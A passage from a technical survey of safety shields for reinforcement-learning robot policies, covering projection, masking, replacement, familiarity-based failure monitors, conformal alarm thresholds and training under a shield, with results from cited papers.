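| Mixture | A network outputs the weights, means and spreads of several normal distributions | Yes | One network evaluation |
| Variational autoencoder | A network turns random numbers into actions | Only a lower bound on the log density, or a sampled estimate | One or more network evaluations |
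| Normalising flow | An invertible network turns noise into actions | Yes | One inverse evaluation in standard designs |
| Diffusion or flow matching | A network turns noise into actions in many small steps | Not directly | Many evaluations and derivatives |

A kernel estimate suits one or two action variables, and a mixture suits tasks that can be done in a few distinct ways. A normalising flow can represent more complicated distributions. It calculates an action's density from the density of the corresponding noise and a factor for how much the network stretches or compresses the space around the action.

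Many current robot policies use diffusion or flow matching. In flow matching, the network assigns a velocity to every point, and the sampler moves random noise along these velocities until it becomes an action. To compute an action's density, the monitor also has to track how much this movement spreads nearby points apart. This requires computing the divergence of the velocity, a sum with one derivative per action variable, at every step.

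These policies often produce a chunk of several future actions. A chunk of 16 actions for a seven-joint arm has 112 variables, so a ten-step calculation needs 1,120 derivatives. Random estimates of the divergence take less computation but add noise. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) describes the computation as prohibitively demanding in high dimensions.

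An alternative is to train several copies of the model and measure how much their velocities differ along the path from noise to action. Strong disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine what to do in this situation. In simulated and real tasks, this score detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. The score measures the policy's uncertainty in a situation, not the probability density of a particular action.

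### Batch-constrained Q-learning with and without a list

Comparing the discrete and continuous versions of batch-constrained Q-learning shows what a designer loses without a usable density. The method is a form of batch reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of data and cannot try anything new. The agent estimates the long-term reward, or value, of each action, but this estimate can be far too high for actions missing from the data. An agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate will then pick those actions, so batch-constrained Q-learning lets it choose only among actions that resemble the data.

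The method was first developed for continuous actions. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) wanted to use the probability of an action given the state but considered it too difficult to estimate in high-dimensional continuous spaces, so they used a variational autoencoder to generate candidate actions instead. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) adapted the method to discrete actions and noted that much of its original complexity came from the continuous actions.

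| Step | Finite list | Real-valued actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from the data | Estimate the probability of every action | Learn to generate similar actions |
| Restrict the choice | Keep actions more than 0.3 times as probable as the most likely one | Generate 10 candidates |
| Allow small improvements | Not needed | A second network shifts each candidate within a set range |
| Choose | Take the remaining action with the highest value | Take the shifted candidate with the highest value |

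In the braking example, moderate braking is the most likely action at 0.55, so the discrete version keeps only actions with a probability above 0.165, which are the two braking actions. A threshold ratio of 0 would remove the restriction, while raising it towards 1 would make the agent imitate the data.

The continuous version needs extra safeguards because its generator can produce actions unlike the data. During use, it clips each random input to between −0.5 and 0.5, a range that contains only 38% of standard normal values. In a test with expert data, allowing larger shifts lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable.

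Both versions worked well as learning algorithms. On simulated robots, the continuous version did at least as well in every task as the policy that had collected the data, while a standard algorithm failed to learn even from a million steps of expert data. The discrete version beat the other methods on all nine Atari games tested, but on most of them it only matched the data-collecting policy run without exploration noise.

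The two versions differ more as monitors, because the discrete one can judge any action by looking up its probability, while the continuous one only supplies its own candidates. A designer could measure the distance from a proposed action to the nearest candidate. But with only ten candidates, even an ordinary action may be far from all of them, since two draws from the seven-dimensional normal distribution above are about 3.6 apart on average.

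### Staying among familiar states

A familiar action can still lead to a state where every action is unfamiliar. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu et al., 2022) addresses this by combining a density with the idea of a control invariant set.

Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and a robot has two options. Option A has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where no action has a density above 0.01. Option B has a density of only 0.2, but the robot can follow it indefinitely with actions whose density is at least 0.1. A threshold on the current density accepts both. A Lyapunov density model rejects A, because it gives each action a score for the least familiar moment on the best available route:

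G(s₀, a₀) = minimum over later actions of (maximum over time of −log P(s, a)).

P is the joint density of states and actions in the training data. The negative logarithm turns low densities into high scores. If the lowest density on the best route is 0.01 for A and 0.1 for B, A scores 4.6 and B scores 2.3. The monitor accepts an action if G is at most −log 0.1, or 2.3. From any accepted pair of state and action, some sequence of later actions keeps the system within the accepted set. Planning further ahead with an ordinary density threshold does not guarantee this. For any planning horizon, Kang and colleagues construct a case where the plan looks familiar until its last step and then leads into unfamiliar states.

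The training algorithm starts with G = −log P. It then repeatedly replaces each score with the larger of −log P for the current action and the lowest G available in the next state. With finitely many actions, it could find that lowest score by checking each one, but because the actions are real-valued, Kang and colleagues train another network to find it. Learning G requires no model of the dynamics because the data contain the next states, though the theory assumes deterministic dynamics.

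Learning errors weaken the guarantee, and so does the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, the guaranteed density after 100 steps is only about 0.002, even without learning errors.

In one experiment, a planner applied the constraint while using a learned model of the dynamics to make a simulated one-legged robot hop to different targets. With a loose threshold the robot fell over, with a medium one it reached the target, and with a strict one it stood still, which was very familiar but did not accomplish the task.

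### Detecting failures of generative robot policies

The density of a diffusion or flow-matching policy takes a lot of computation to evaluate, so recent monitors use other warning signs. Many of these monitors learn only from successful runs, because collecting failures can damage the robot and no dataset would cover every way to fail.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, mainly judge whether the robot's observations look familiar. Their best-performing score uses a flow model to turn an observation into noise. A familiar observation should produce a noise vector of typical length, so an unusually long one triggers a warning. This method doesn't need to compute the divergence and took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per time step, compared with 1.45 seconds for an earlier detector that compares 256 sampled action predictions.

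They tested nine scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. With the best score in each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm, so random guessing gives 50%. A designer who has to pick one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

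*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that measures how unfamiliar the observations are and how uncertain the policy's actions are. FIPER measures unfamiliarity with a small network trained to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar observations. The small network copies them poorly when an observation is unfamiliar. To measure uncertainty, FIPER samples many action chunks, sorts the values of each variable into bins, and calculates the entropy. If a policy steers at either −20° or +20°, the variance is large but the samples fill only a few bins, so the entropy stays low. FIPER adds up each signal over a short time window and raises an alarm only if both are high.

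*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation for vision-language-action models. One of its two detectors measures how far the policy's last-layer features are from those in the training data, without repeatedly sampling actions.

### Setting the alarm threshold

A warning score has no natural threshold, but conformal prediction can set one from successful calibration runs. The simplest version takes the highest score from each of n runs and sorts these values in ascending order. For a false-alarm rate of at most δ, the threshold is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 50 runs and a δ of 10%, this is the 46th value.

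If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the ranking. The probability that it exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 5/51, or 9.8%. This bound holds for any score and any distribution. More elaborate versions vary the threshold during the run, because scores often rise as a task progresses.

Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated and two real tasks. They compared two conformal thresholds with a simpler threshold that takes a separate quantile at each time step and carries no guarantee for the whole run.

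| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures detected | False alarms among successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals high | Separate quantiles | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals high | Conformal, varies with time | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals high | Conformal, constant | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal high | Conformal, constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal high | Separate quantiles | 100% | 95% |

The version that detected 91% of failures scored best on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and speed. It raised the alarm after 30% of the maximum episode length on average, but the conformal guarantee doesn't apply to it. For every method, the researchers also chose the time window and threshold type that performed best on these same tasks, so results on a new task may be worse.

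The two conformal versions with both signals had false-alarm rates above their targets of 1% to 10%. This doesn't contradict the theory, because the tests included successful runs under changed conditions. With ten calibration runs, as in the real tasks, the lowest false-alarm rate that the ranking argument can guarantee is 1/11, or about 9%.

The guarantee can fail badly when conditions change. On the real robot, Xu and colleagues changed the starting conditions, for example by using a green towel instead of a white or grey one, but kept the old threshold. In some of these tests, nearly every successful run raised an alarm. Calibrating with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a designer rarely has these in advance. A shield that changes the policy's actions can also alter the distribution of runs, which may invalidate a threshold calibrated without the shield.

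Calibrating a monitor on successes also does not limit missed failures, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms but misses every failure. Limiting missed failures requires examples of failure, and the limit again depends on the conditions. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a detector trained on the periods before failures, with bounds on both false alarms and missed failures. On unseen tasks, the bounds held in up to 86% of runs, compared with at most 21% for other methods.

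### Familiar actions and safe actions

An action that is common in the demonstrations can still be unsafe. Suppose the demonstrations come from dry roads, where good drivers coast when they are 24 m from the wall at 10 m/s. If rain halves the braking, as in the earlier example, the car needs 20 m to stop. Braking immediately would prevent a crash, but after half a second of coasting only 19 m are left. If the monitor's inputs don't show that the road is wet, coasting still looks normal.

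A safe action can be unfamiliar. Careful drivers seldom brake fully, so the demonstrations may not include emergency braking. A familiarity check that applied to every command would then block emergency braking even when it is the fallback action. The designer should exempt a fallback from the check if it has been verified separately.

Unfamiliar observations do not necessarily lead to failure either. Römer and colleagues (2026) state that a change in observations is not by itself a reliable sign of failure for modern general-purpose robot policies, because the policy may cope with it. FIPER requires two signals for the same reason.

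These monitors also do not provide a safe alternative action, so the benefit of an alarm depends on what the robot does next. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors together with the interventions they trigger, using 1,562 episodes and 128,340 possible continuations. Some monitors did well on detection and timing but made outcomes worse overall when the evaluation included false alarms and the drawbacks of intervening.

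FIPER's detection rates show how this can happen. If 10 of 100 runs would fail, a monitor that detects 91% of failures and has a 35% false-alarm rate raises about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones. Even if stopping the robot always prevented the failure, stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile only if a failure were at least 3.5 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

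## Training a policy behind a shield

Designers often train a policy in simulation, where crashes do no harm, and switch on the shield only when the real machine starts work. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this can fail because a policy trained without a shield may come to rely on unsafe states or actions. For example, a delivery robot might learn a shortcut through a gap that is too narrow under the shield's safety limits. Once switched on, the shield would stop the robot at the gap, and the robot would not have learned another route.

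Training with the shield avoids this problem but makes it unclear which action the learning algorithm should record. For example, suppose the braking car's policy proposes +1 m/s², the shield changes this to −0.91 m/s², and the car earns a reward. The algorithm has to store an action with that reward, and it could store either the one the policy proposed or the one the car executed.

### Which action to record

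Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. In the table, r is the reward for the step.

| Option | What the algorithm stores for this step |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | +1 with reward r |
| Proposed action with a penalty | +1 with reward r minus a penalty |
| Executed action | −0.91 with reward r |
| Both | +1 with reward r minus a penalty, and −0.91 with reward r |

On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, learn only from actions that the current policy has just chosen, and their updates assume that each recorded action came from that policy's distribution. The action the policy proposes meets this assumption. If the shield replaces it, the executed action does not, and recording the executed action can make an update counterproductive.

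Suppose the policy is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and braking at 0.91 m/s² turns out better than expected. An algorithm that records −0.91 lowers the mean towards that value. But the car executes −0.91 whenever the policy proposes a higher value, so lowering the mean to −0.1 reduces the probability of executing −0.91 from 82% to 79%.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* cites a 2020 proof by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that resolves this for projection. The policy gradient is correct on average if the algorithm combines the probability density of the proposed action with the value of the executed one. The algorithm then doesn't need the density of the executed action, which generally has no closed-form expression after projection.

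Off-policy algorithms can learn from stored experience regardless of which policy produced it. Many of them train a critic, a network that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each state. The executed action is valid training data for the critic, because braking at 0.91 m/s² did lead to the recorded reward. However, a critic trained only on executed actions has no data on the unsafe actions that the policy proposes. If it overestimates the reward of some of these actions, the policy may drift towards them, and the shield then has to intervene more often.

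Recording both actions fills this gap, because the critic also learns that proposing +1 earns less. In an on-policy algorithm, the extra entry for the executed action, −0.91, causes the same error as recording that action alone. OptLayer, a 2018 method by Pham and colleagues, first updates the policy on the proposed action with a penalty, then on the executed one.

In experiments with five learning algorithms, Krasowski and colleagues found that penalizing the policy whenever the shield intervened improved training. In their pendulum and drone tasks, the safest states also earn the most reward, so a penalty for unsafe proposals pushes the policy toward higher reward. Penalties can be less helpful when the best route passes close to danger.

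### Action aliasing

Projection changes proposed accelerations of 0, +1 and +2.5 m/s² all to −0.91 m/s². The three proposals therefore lead to the same next state and earn the same reward, a problem called action aliasing. The algorithm cannot learn from these rewards whether the policy should propose more braking or less.

This doesn't reduce the reward if the gentlest safe braking is also the best action. But suppose braking at 2 m/s² would give a more comfortable stop and a higher reward. A policy whose mean proposal is +1 gets a higher reward only when it samples an action below −0.91. With a standard deviation of 1, about 3% of its proposals are that low. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5, the share falls to about 0.007%.

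With several action variables, projection removes only some of the information in a proposed action. In the power-budget example, the shield changes a proposal of (1, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.3), and it would do the same to (0.8, 0.4) or (2, 1.6). Shifting power from one motor to the other still changes the executed action, so the policy can learn from these proposals how to divide the budget, but not whether to use less than all of it.

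When projection sends proposals to the same corner of the safe set, it removes all the differences between them. If both motors must also have non-negative power, projection changes (1.5, 0.1) and every proposal close to it to (1, 0).

### The shield in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* compares two ways of including a projection shield in training. In the first, the shield counts as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no changes. When the policy proposes +1, the environment responds as if the car had braked gently, and the critic learns the value of proposing +1.

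In the second arrangement, the shield is the last layer of the policy. The critic learns the value of executed actions only, and the algorithm has to calculate how changing the proposed action would change the executed one.

Action aliasing affects both arrangements, but the information is lost at a different point in each. This is easiest to see with a deterministic policy, which outputs a single action for each state. The algorithm improves such a policy by using the critic's slope to find which change in the action would increase the long-term reward.

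When the shield is part of the environment, the critic should give the same value to all proposals that the shield maps to the same action. A perfect critic is therefore flat in the direction perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set, and the policy receives no signal to move in that direction. An imperfect critic may still have a slope in that direction, which can help the policy leave the flat region.

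When the shield is part of the policy, the critic's slope can be correct, but the algorithm multiplies it by the shield's Jacobian. This is a matrix that contains the derivative of each executed action variable with respect to each proposed one. For the car, it is a single number, which is 0 for every proposal above −0.91. For the two motors at the power limit, the Jacobian is

| | Change in proposed a₁ | Change in proposed a₂ |
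|---|---|---|
| **Effect on executed a₁** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Effect on executed a₂** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Raising the first proposal by 0.1 changes the executed action by (+0.05, −0.05), but raising both by 0.1 changes nothing, so the matrix lacks full rank. At the corner (1, 0), all four entries are zero. Researchers call this the zero-gradient problem. Unlike the flat critic, it does not depend on how well the critic has learned.

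The researchers showed both effects by training critics for one fixed state of a simulated drone and updating a policy 50 times. Without a shield, the policy reached the best safe action. With the shield in the environment, it stayed outside the safe set and would have missed the best action even after projection. With the shield in the policy, it also failed to improve in the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

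### When the two arrangements are equivalent

The same paper proves that the best achievable expected return is equal in both arrangements. The proof assumes that the safe set is convex and never empty, so that every proposed action has exactly one nearest safe action. Since projection leaves safe actions unchanged, any behaviour possible in one arrangement is also possible in the other. Training may still fail to find the best policy in either one.

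A second proof shows that some algorithms learn in exactly the same way in both arrangements. These algorithms train stochastic policies with a critic that estimates the value of states rather than actions. They use generalised advantage estimation to calculate an action's advantage from the rewards and state values that follow. Neither depends on whether the algorithm records the proposed or the executed action. With the gradient from Gros and colleagues and the same initial networks and settings, every update is therefore identical.

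This result covers advantage actor-critic (A2C), a basic on-policy algorithm. The analysis leaves out PPO and SAC, which modify the basic policy gradient.

### Restoring the lost signal

When the shield is part of the environment, the usual remedy for action aliasing is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is often a weight w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With w = 1, the penalties for the car's proposals of 0, +1 and +2.5 m/s² are about 0.8, 3.6 and 11.6. This encourages the policy to propose actions closer to the safe set. The policy also learns to avoid states where the shield is likely to intervene later, because the penalties count towards its long-term reward.

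A penalty that grows with the distance is more informative than a fixed one, which would treat all three proposals alike. Markgraf and Althoff (2023) found that proportional penalties often led to better results than fixed penalties or no penalty, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues (2025) confirmed this on real drones.

When the shield is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot repair the Jacobian. Designers can instead add the squared distance to the policy's loss, so that its gradient reaches the policy without depending on the critic. This per-sample loss depends only on the current step, and it vanishes when the proposal reaches the boundary of the safe set, so it never pushes the policy into the interior.

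*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proposes a penalty critic, a second network that estimates all future penalties after a given proposal. Suppose the car's policy will propose coasting at the next step. If the car brakes at 0.91 m/s² now, it will then have to brake fully, with a penalty of 5² = 25. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s² now, that penalty falls to about 8.6. Neither action incurs a penalty now, but the critic can learn to estimate a lower future penalty for the stronger braking.

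### How much the remedies helped

The researchers tested the remedies on four simulated tasks. One was to stabilise a pendulum, another was to stabilise a drone, and a third was a version of the Seeker navigation task. In the fourth, the policy controlled a building's battery and heat pump to keep the temperature comfortable and the electricity bill low.

The table shows average returns for TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. The returns are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Each result comes from seven training runs. For the remedies, the table shows the result with the best of four penalty weights between 0.1 and 2.

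| Arrangement | Pendulum | Drone | Seeker | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield in environment | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| With reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Shield in policy | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| With per-sample loss | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| With penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the shield in the policy gave much worse results in three of the four tasks, partly because some training runs never found a good policy. This fits the theory, since the zero-gradient problem is always present, while how flat the critic becomes depends on its training.

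With a remedy, the shield in the policy did at least as well as the shield in the environment. The penalty critic had a better average than the per-sample loss in three tasks. The per-sample loss did better in Seeker, where the best safe action usually lies on the boundary of the safe set, so moving further inside gains little. Returns varied widely, with standard deviations of around 20 in Seeker. The comparison also favours the remedies, because the best of four weights was chosen after seeing the results.

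Differentiating through the shield also slows training. Over 10,000 training steps, the versions with the shield in the policy took about 3.6 to 12.5 times as long as the basic version with the shield in the environment. The gap was smallest in Seeker, where the shield only had to check whether an action was in a given set. Putting the shield in the environment is therefore the sensible first choice. Putting it in the policy becomes attractive if longer training is acceptable and the task rewards staying well inside the safe set.

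For A2C, the two arrangements without remedies produced identical returns in all four tasks, as the proof implies. On the pendulum, a penalty with a weight of 0.5 raised the average return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156.

### Computing gradients through the simulator and the shield

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate from samples how an action affects the reward. A differentiable simulator can calculate this effect directly, which usually gives a less noisy gradient and lets the policy learn from fewer interactions. Walter and colleagues developed the first provably safe shield for training with a differentiable simulator.

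The algorithm applies the chain rule. It uses the simulator to compute how the executed action affects the reward, directly and through the next state, then multiplies the result by the shield's Jacobian to get the effect of the proposed action. Later rewards depend on earlier actions through a longer chain, which can pass through the shield many times.

Walter and colleagues therefore require a shield to always return a safe action and its output to change continuously with the proposed action. Ideally, the shield should also be continuously differentiable, have a full-rank Jacobian, and intervene as little as possible.

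They studied two existing designs, boundary projection and the ray mask, which satisfy different items on this list. Projection leaves safe actions unchanged but has a rank-deficient Jacobian. The ray mask changes proposals of 0, +1 and +2.5 m/s² to about −1.85, −1.47 and −0.91, so they remain distinct. The learning signal is weaker for high proposals but never disappears. However, the ray mask also changes safe proposals.

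Walter and colleagues adapted these designs, for example by changing the derivatives that the shield passes back to the learning algorithm. In three simulated control tasks, their shielded policies performed at least as well and learned at least as fast as both policies trained without a shield and policies trained with methods that estimate gradients from samples.

The approach requires a differentiable simulator and safe sets in a convex form such as zonotopes. Contact between objects changes forces abruptly, which can make the calculated gradients misleading. Gradients are also unstable over long chains of steps. If each step multiplies the gradient by 0.9, less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 steps. Some algorithms avoid this by ending the chain after a few steps and using a critic to estimate the remaining reward.

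### A differentiable shield that predicts falls

If no reliable model of the safe set is available, the shield can learn one while the policy trains. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* describes this approach for a four-legged robot. The robot may not fall until several steps after it stumbles, so the safety critic predicts whether it will stay upright for the next H steps.

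Training the critic requires examples of falls, which become rare as the policy improves. The method therefore stores safe and unsafe examples separately and keeps training on both. It gives less weight to a fall that happens many steps later, because the link between the current state and that fall is less certain. Five networks make the prediction independently, and the shield averages the most pessimistic results.

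The shield then approximates the critic as linear in the action. This gives one constraint, g · a ≥ c, and a correction similar to Dalal and colleagues' formula:

a* = a + g × max(0, c − g · a) / (g · g + σ²/λ).

Here σ measures how much the five networks disagree, and λ is a constant set to 1,000. The term σ²/λ makes the shield correct less when the networks disagree more, so the correction no longer satisfies the linear constraint exactly. The effect is small unless g is close to zero.

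The policy trains with PPO plus an anticipation loss, the squared distance between the policy's average action and the shield's output. It resembles the per-sample loss, but the shield's constraint accounts for the next H steps, so a loss on the current action also reflects some later danger.

In simulated tests with noisy commands, sudden pushes and uneven ground, a Unitree Go2 robot using the method generally fell less often than one using PPO alone or PPO with a barrier function learned by a neural network. Under frequent command noise, the robot almost always failed with PPO alone but still completed many episodes with the shield.

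Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, gave the best compromise, while looking 50 steps ahead made the critic harder to train and often too cautious. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it is unclear which value the main experiments used.

The safety critic also gave earlier warnings than SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On flat ground, it predicted falls about 30 steps ahead on average and missed 8% of unsafe episodes, while SafeFall predicted them 12 steps ahead and missed 17%. These error rates are hard to interpret, because the reported accuracy of about 62% is far lower than they imply. The results support the method as a way to reduce falls in simulation, but they do not guarantee safety, because both the critic and its linear approximation can be wrong.

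### Policies that depend on the shield

A policy can earn a high return behind a shield without learning to act safely. If the braking car's policy always proposes +2.5 m/s², projection still stops the car in time, but without the shield the car would accelerate into the wall.

This can happen in practice. In the drone task, the TD3 policy with the shield in the environment triggered about 194 interventions per test episode. Adding a penalty with a weight of 2 reduced this to 46 and improved the return. With A2C on the pendulum, a weight of 0.5 reduced interventions from 170 per episode to fewer than one.

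A policy that depends on the shield does not make the machine unsafe while the shield works as intended. But such a policy offers no protection if a sensor fails or the shield's model is wrong, and the shield's frequent corrections can make the motion rough. A designer who wants the policy to be a second layer of protection has to train it to propose safe actions, then test it in simulation with the shield switched off.

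### Changing actions before an emergency stop

In the system used in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023), the robot carries out each action over several short time steps. At each step, as in model predictive shielding, the shield checks that the robot could still stop safely after the next one. An action can therefore start normally and end in an emergency stop halfway through. The paper reduces these abrupt interventions by checking actions earlier.

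The method first checks whether completing the action and then stopping could lead to a collision. If so, it changes the action before the robot begins it. Proactive replacement tries random alternatives until one passes, while proactive projection looks for a safe target position close to the intended one. If neither finds a suitable action, the robot uses a neutral command, such as not moving. The original shield remains active throughout, so errors in this additional step do not weaken the guarantee.

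Thumm and colleagues tested the method on a simulated six-joint arm working near a person. With the shield alone, emergency manoeuvres interrupted 2.5% of actions, and up to 7.5% early in training. Adding either proactive method, replacement or projection, reduced the share to about 0.25%. Replacement did not lower performance, and projection lowered it only slightly.

In simulated navigation tasks, projection worked better than replacement, because random sampling often failed to find a safe alternative. On a real robot arm, both methods produced smoother movements.

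The tenfold reduction refers only to emergency manoeuvres. Proactive replacement and projection also correct the policy's actions, so the policy may still depend on them. They make the machine's behaviour smoother, whereas a penalty is meant to change the actions the policy proposes.

### Penalties that make a policy timid

An agent penalized for each shield intervention can avoid every penalty by staying far from danger, even if it never completes its task. Thumm and colleagues found that in one navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent put avoiding the shield ahead of everything else, and its performance dropped sharply.

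For example, if a robot receives an average task reward of 0.01 per step and triggers the shield in 10% of steps, a penalty of 0.1 per trigger cancels its entire reward, so standing still is just as good. Early in training, when the robot receives less reward and triggers the shield more often, even a smaller penalty can make standing still the better option.

Thumm and colleagues also tried an algorithm that adjusts the penalty automatically to keep interventions below a set limit. It received less reward than proactive projection in the navigation tasks. On the robot arm, it failed to learn a policy that both performed well and reduced interventions, even after extensive tuning.

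The results in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* show similar problems with proportional penalties. On the pendulum, TD3 with the shield in the environment almost never needed a correction, yet a penalty with a weight of 2 lowered its return from −11.5 to −45.5. In the energy task, a weight of 1 eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

A stronger penalty can even increase the number of interventions. With A2C in the Seeker task, the shield intervened about 57 times per episode without a penalty and 100 times with a penalty weight of 2. The agent also performed worse on the task, with its return falling from −19.5 to −56.1.

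A designer should therefore start with a small penalty and compare the agent's return and intervention rate with those of an agent trained without a penalty. In the energy task, the penalty weight that led to the fewest interventions also led to a lower return than training without a penalty.

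## Comparing the methods and testing a finished shield

Results from separate papers rarely show whether replacement, projection or masking works best, because each paper has its own task, safety check and learning algorithm. A fair comparison keeps these the same and changes only how the shield corrects an action.

### One safety check, three kinds of shield

Krasowski and colleagues ran such a comparison on two simulated tasks. The first was balancing a pendulum, which has two state variables and one action variable. The second was holding a drone at a fixed point while random forces pushed it. The drone moved only in a vertical plane, so it had six state variables and two action variables.

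The experiments used five algorithms: TD3, SAC, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and DQN, which learns the value of each action in a finite list. Each combination of algorithm and shield had ten training runs, with 60,000 steps per run on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. Every shield used the same control invariant set. In the main comparison, the replacement shield chose a safe action at random. The masks for continuous actions were the early interval masks, which narrow the range of each action variable so that the allowed actions form a box.

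No shielded agent left the safe set during or after training. On the drone, the trained policies from the three continuous algorithms had violation rates of 94% to 96% without a shield.

The table shows the average reward on the drone task over 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are intervention rates. Masking has no percentage because its published rate measures the size of the safe action set instead.

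| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and projection −0.20. Averaged over the algorithms, replacement had the highest reward and intervened less often than projection. But the interval mask was the best method with TD3 and the worst with continuous PPO, where the gaps between methods were about as large as the variation between episodes.

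The choice of replacement action also mattered. A fallback controller did better than random safe actions with continuous PPO (−0.27 compared with −0.39) but worse with discrete PPO, TD3 and SAC. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the fallback did better in energy management, so neither option is better in general.

With projection, rounding errors also sometimes left the solver without a solution, and a few unsafe proposals in a row could shrink the safe action set to almost nothing. Krasowski and colleagues therefore advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. They found replacement the easiest method to implement for continuous actions.

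### What two small tasks can show

The benchmark is good evidence that all three corrections can enforce the same safety check and that a simple correction can perform well. It is weaker evidence for how the methods rank. On the pendulum, nearly all methods and most policies without a shield scored between −0.06 and −0.11, so the ranking depends on the drone results. The drone earns the most reward in its safest states, so corrections that push it away from the edge of the safe region also tend to raise its reward.

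Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real machines, because engineers often describe a complex machine with a simpler model plus a disturbance term. That argument supports reusing the safety check, but it is weaker support for reusing the corrections. A seven-joint arm has seven action variables however simple its model is, and drawing a random safe action is much harder in seven dimensions than in two. The random forces on the drone also came from the bounded set used in the safety check, so the absence of violations confirms the proof and the software but doesn't show that the model would match a real drone.

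Later experiments support this caution. Random replacement did worse than masking on Stolz and colleagues' six-motor walking robot and worse than projection in Thumm and colleagues' navigation tasks. Beaudin and colleagues tested a mask on real robot arms. They chose masking partly because projection onto the boundary often makes learning and operation unstable.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a simulated car with more than 40 observation variables, but it compares only two ways of triggering a fallback. The first uses a learned estimate of how safe the car is, and the second predicts whether the car can still reach a safe state. Only the second comes with a proof, which relies on a stopped car being safe in these tasks. Each of these larger comparisons leaves out at least one of the three corrections, so the overall ranking for large machines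 is still unknown.

### Matching the method to the machine

The designer's choice depends mostly on what is available for the particular machine.

| Dynamics | Safe action set | Action variables | Time per decision | Verified fallback | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any shape | 1 or 2 | Enough to check the whole list | Add it to the list | Finite list with a mask |
| Known | Any shape | Any number | Enough to simulate one recovery | Required | Model predictive shielding |
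| Known, linear in the action | Convex | Several | Enough for a quadratic program | Needed if the solver fails | Projection |
| Known | Separate pieces | Few | Tens of milliseconds or more | Needed if the solver is late | Mixed-integer projection, or projection onto one piece |
| Known | Large convex part that the shield can compute | Up to six in tests | Enough to compute the set | Needed if the shield finds no set | Ray or generator mask, used from the start of training |
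| Learned, with reliable error bounds | Any shape | Any number | Enough to predict one recovery | Required | Recovery-based shielding |
| Unknown, but demonstrations exist | Unknown | Any number | Depends on the monitor | A safe stop, if there is one | Familiarity monitor, without a guarantee |

If several rows fit, a verified fallback is the simplest starting point. Projection is worth the extra work if full interventions would disrupt the task.

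*FAITH* (2026) raises two objections to projection on machines with many action variables. First, if the safety constraint is a learned, nonlinear function, finding the closest safe action can take too much computation. Second, if no action satisfies the constraint, projection does not identify the least harmful one. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s and 9 m from a wall cannot stop in time, so no acceleration satisfies the constraint. Full braking would reduce the impact speed to about 3.2 m/s, but the shield needs a separate rule to select it.

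### What to measure

A test should compare the policy alone, the policy with the shield, and the fallback alone, all from the same starting states. The policy should run alone only in simulation. The fallback-only runs show how much the policy contributes, which matters because a good score can come entirely from the fallback, as it did for Goodall and Belardinelli's Hopper robot.

| Measurement | What to record |
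|---|---|
| Violations | Number of runs with at least one, and the worst case |
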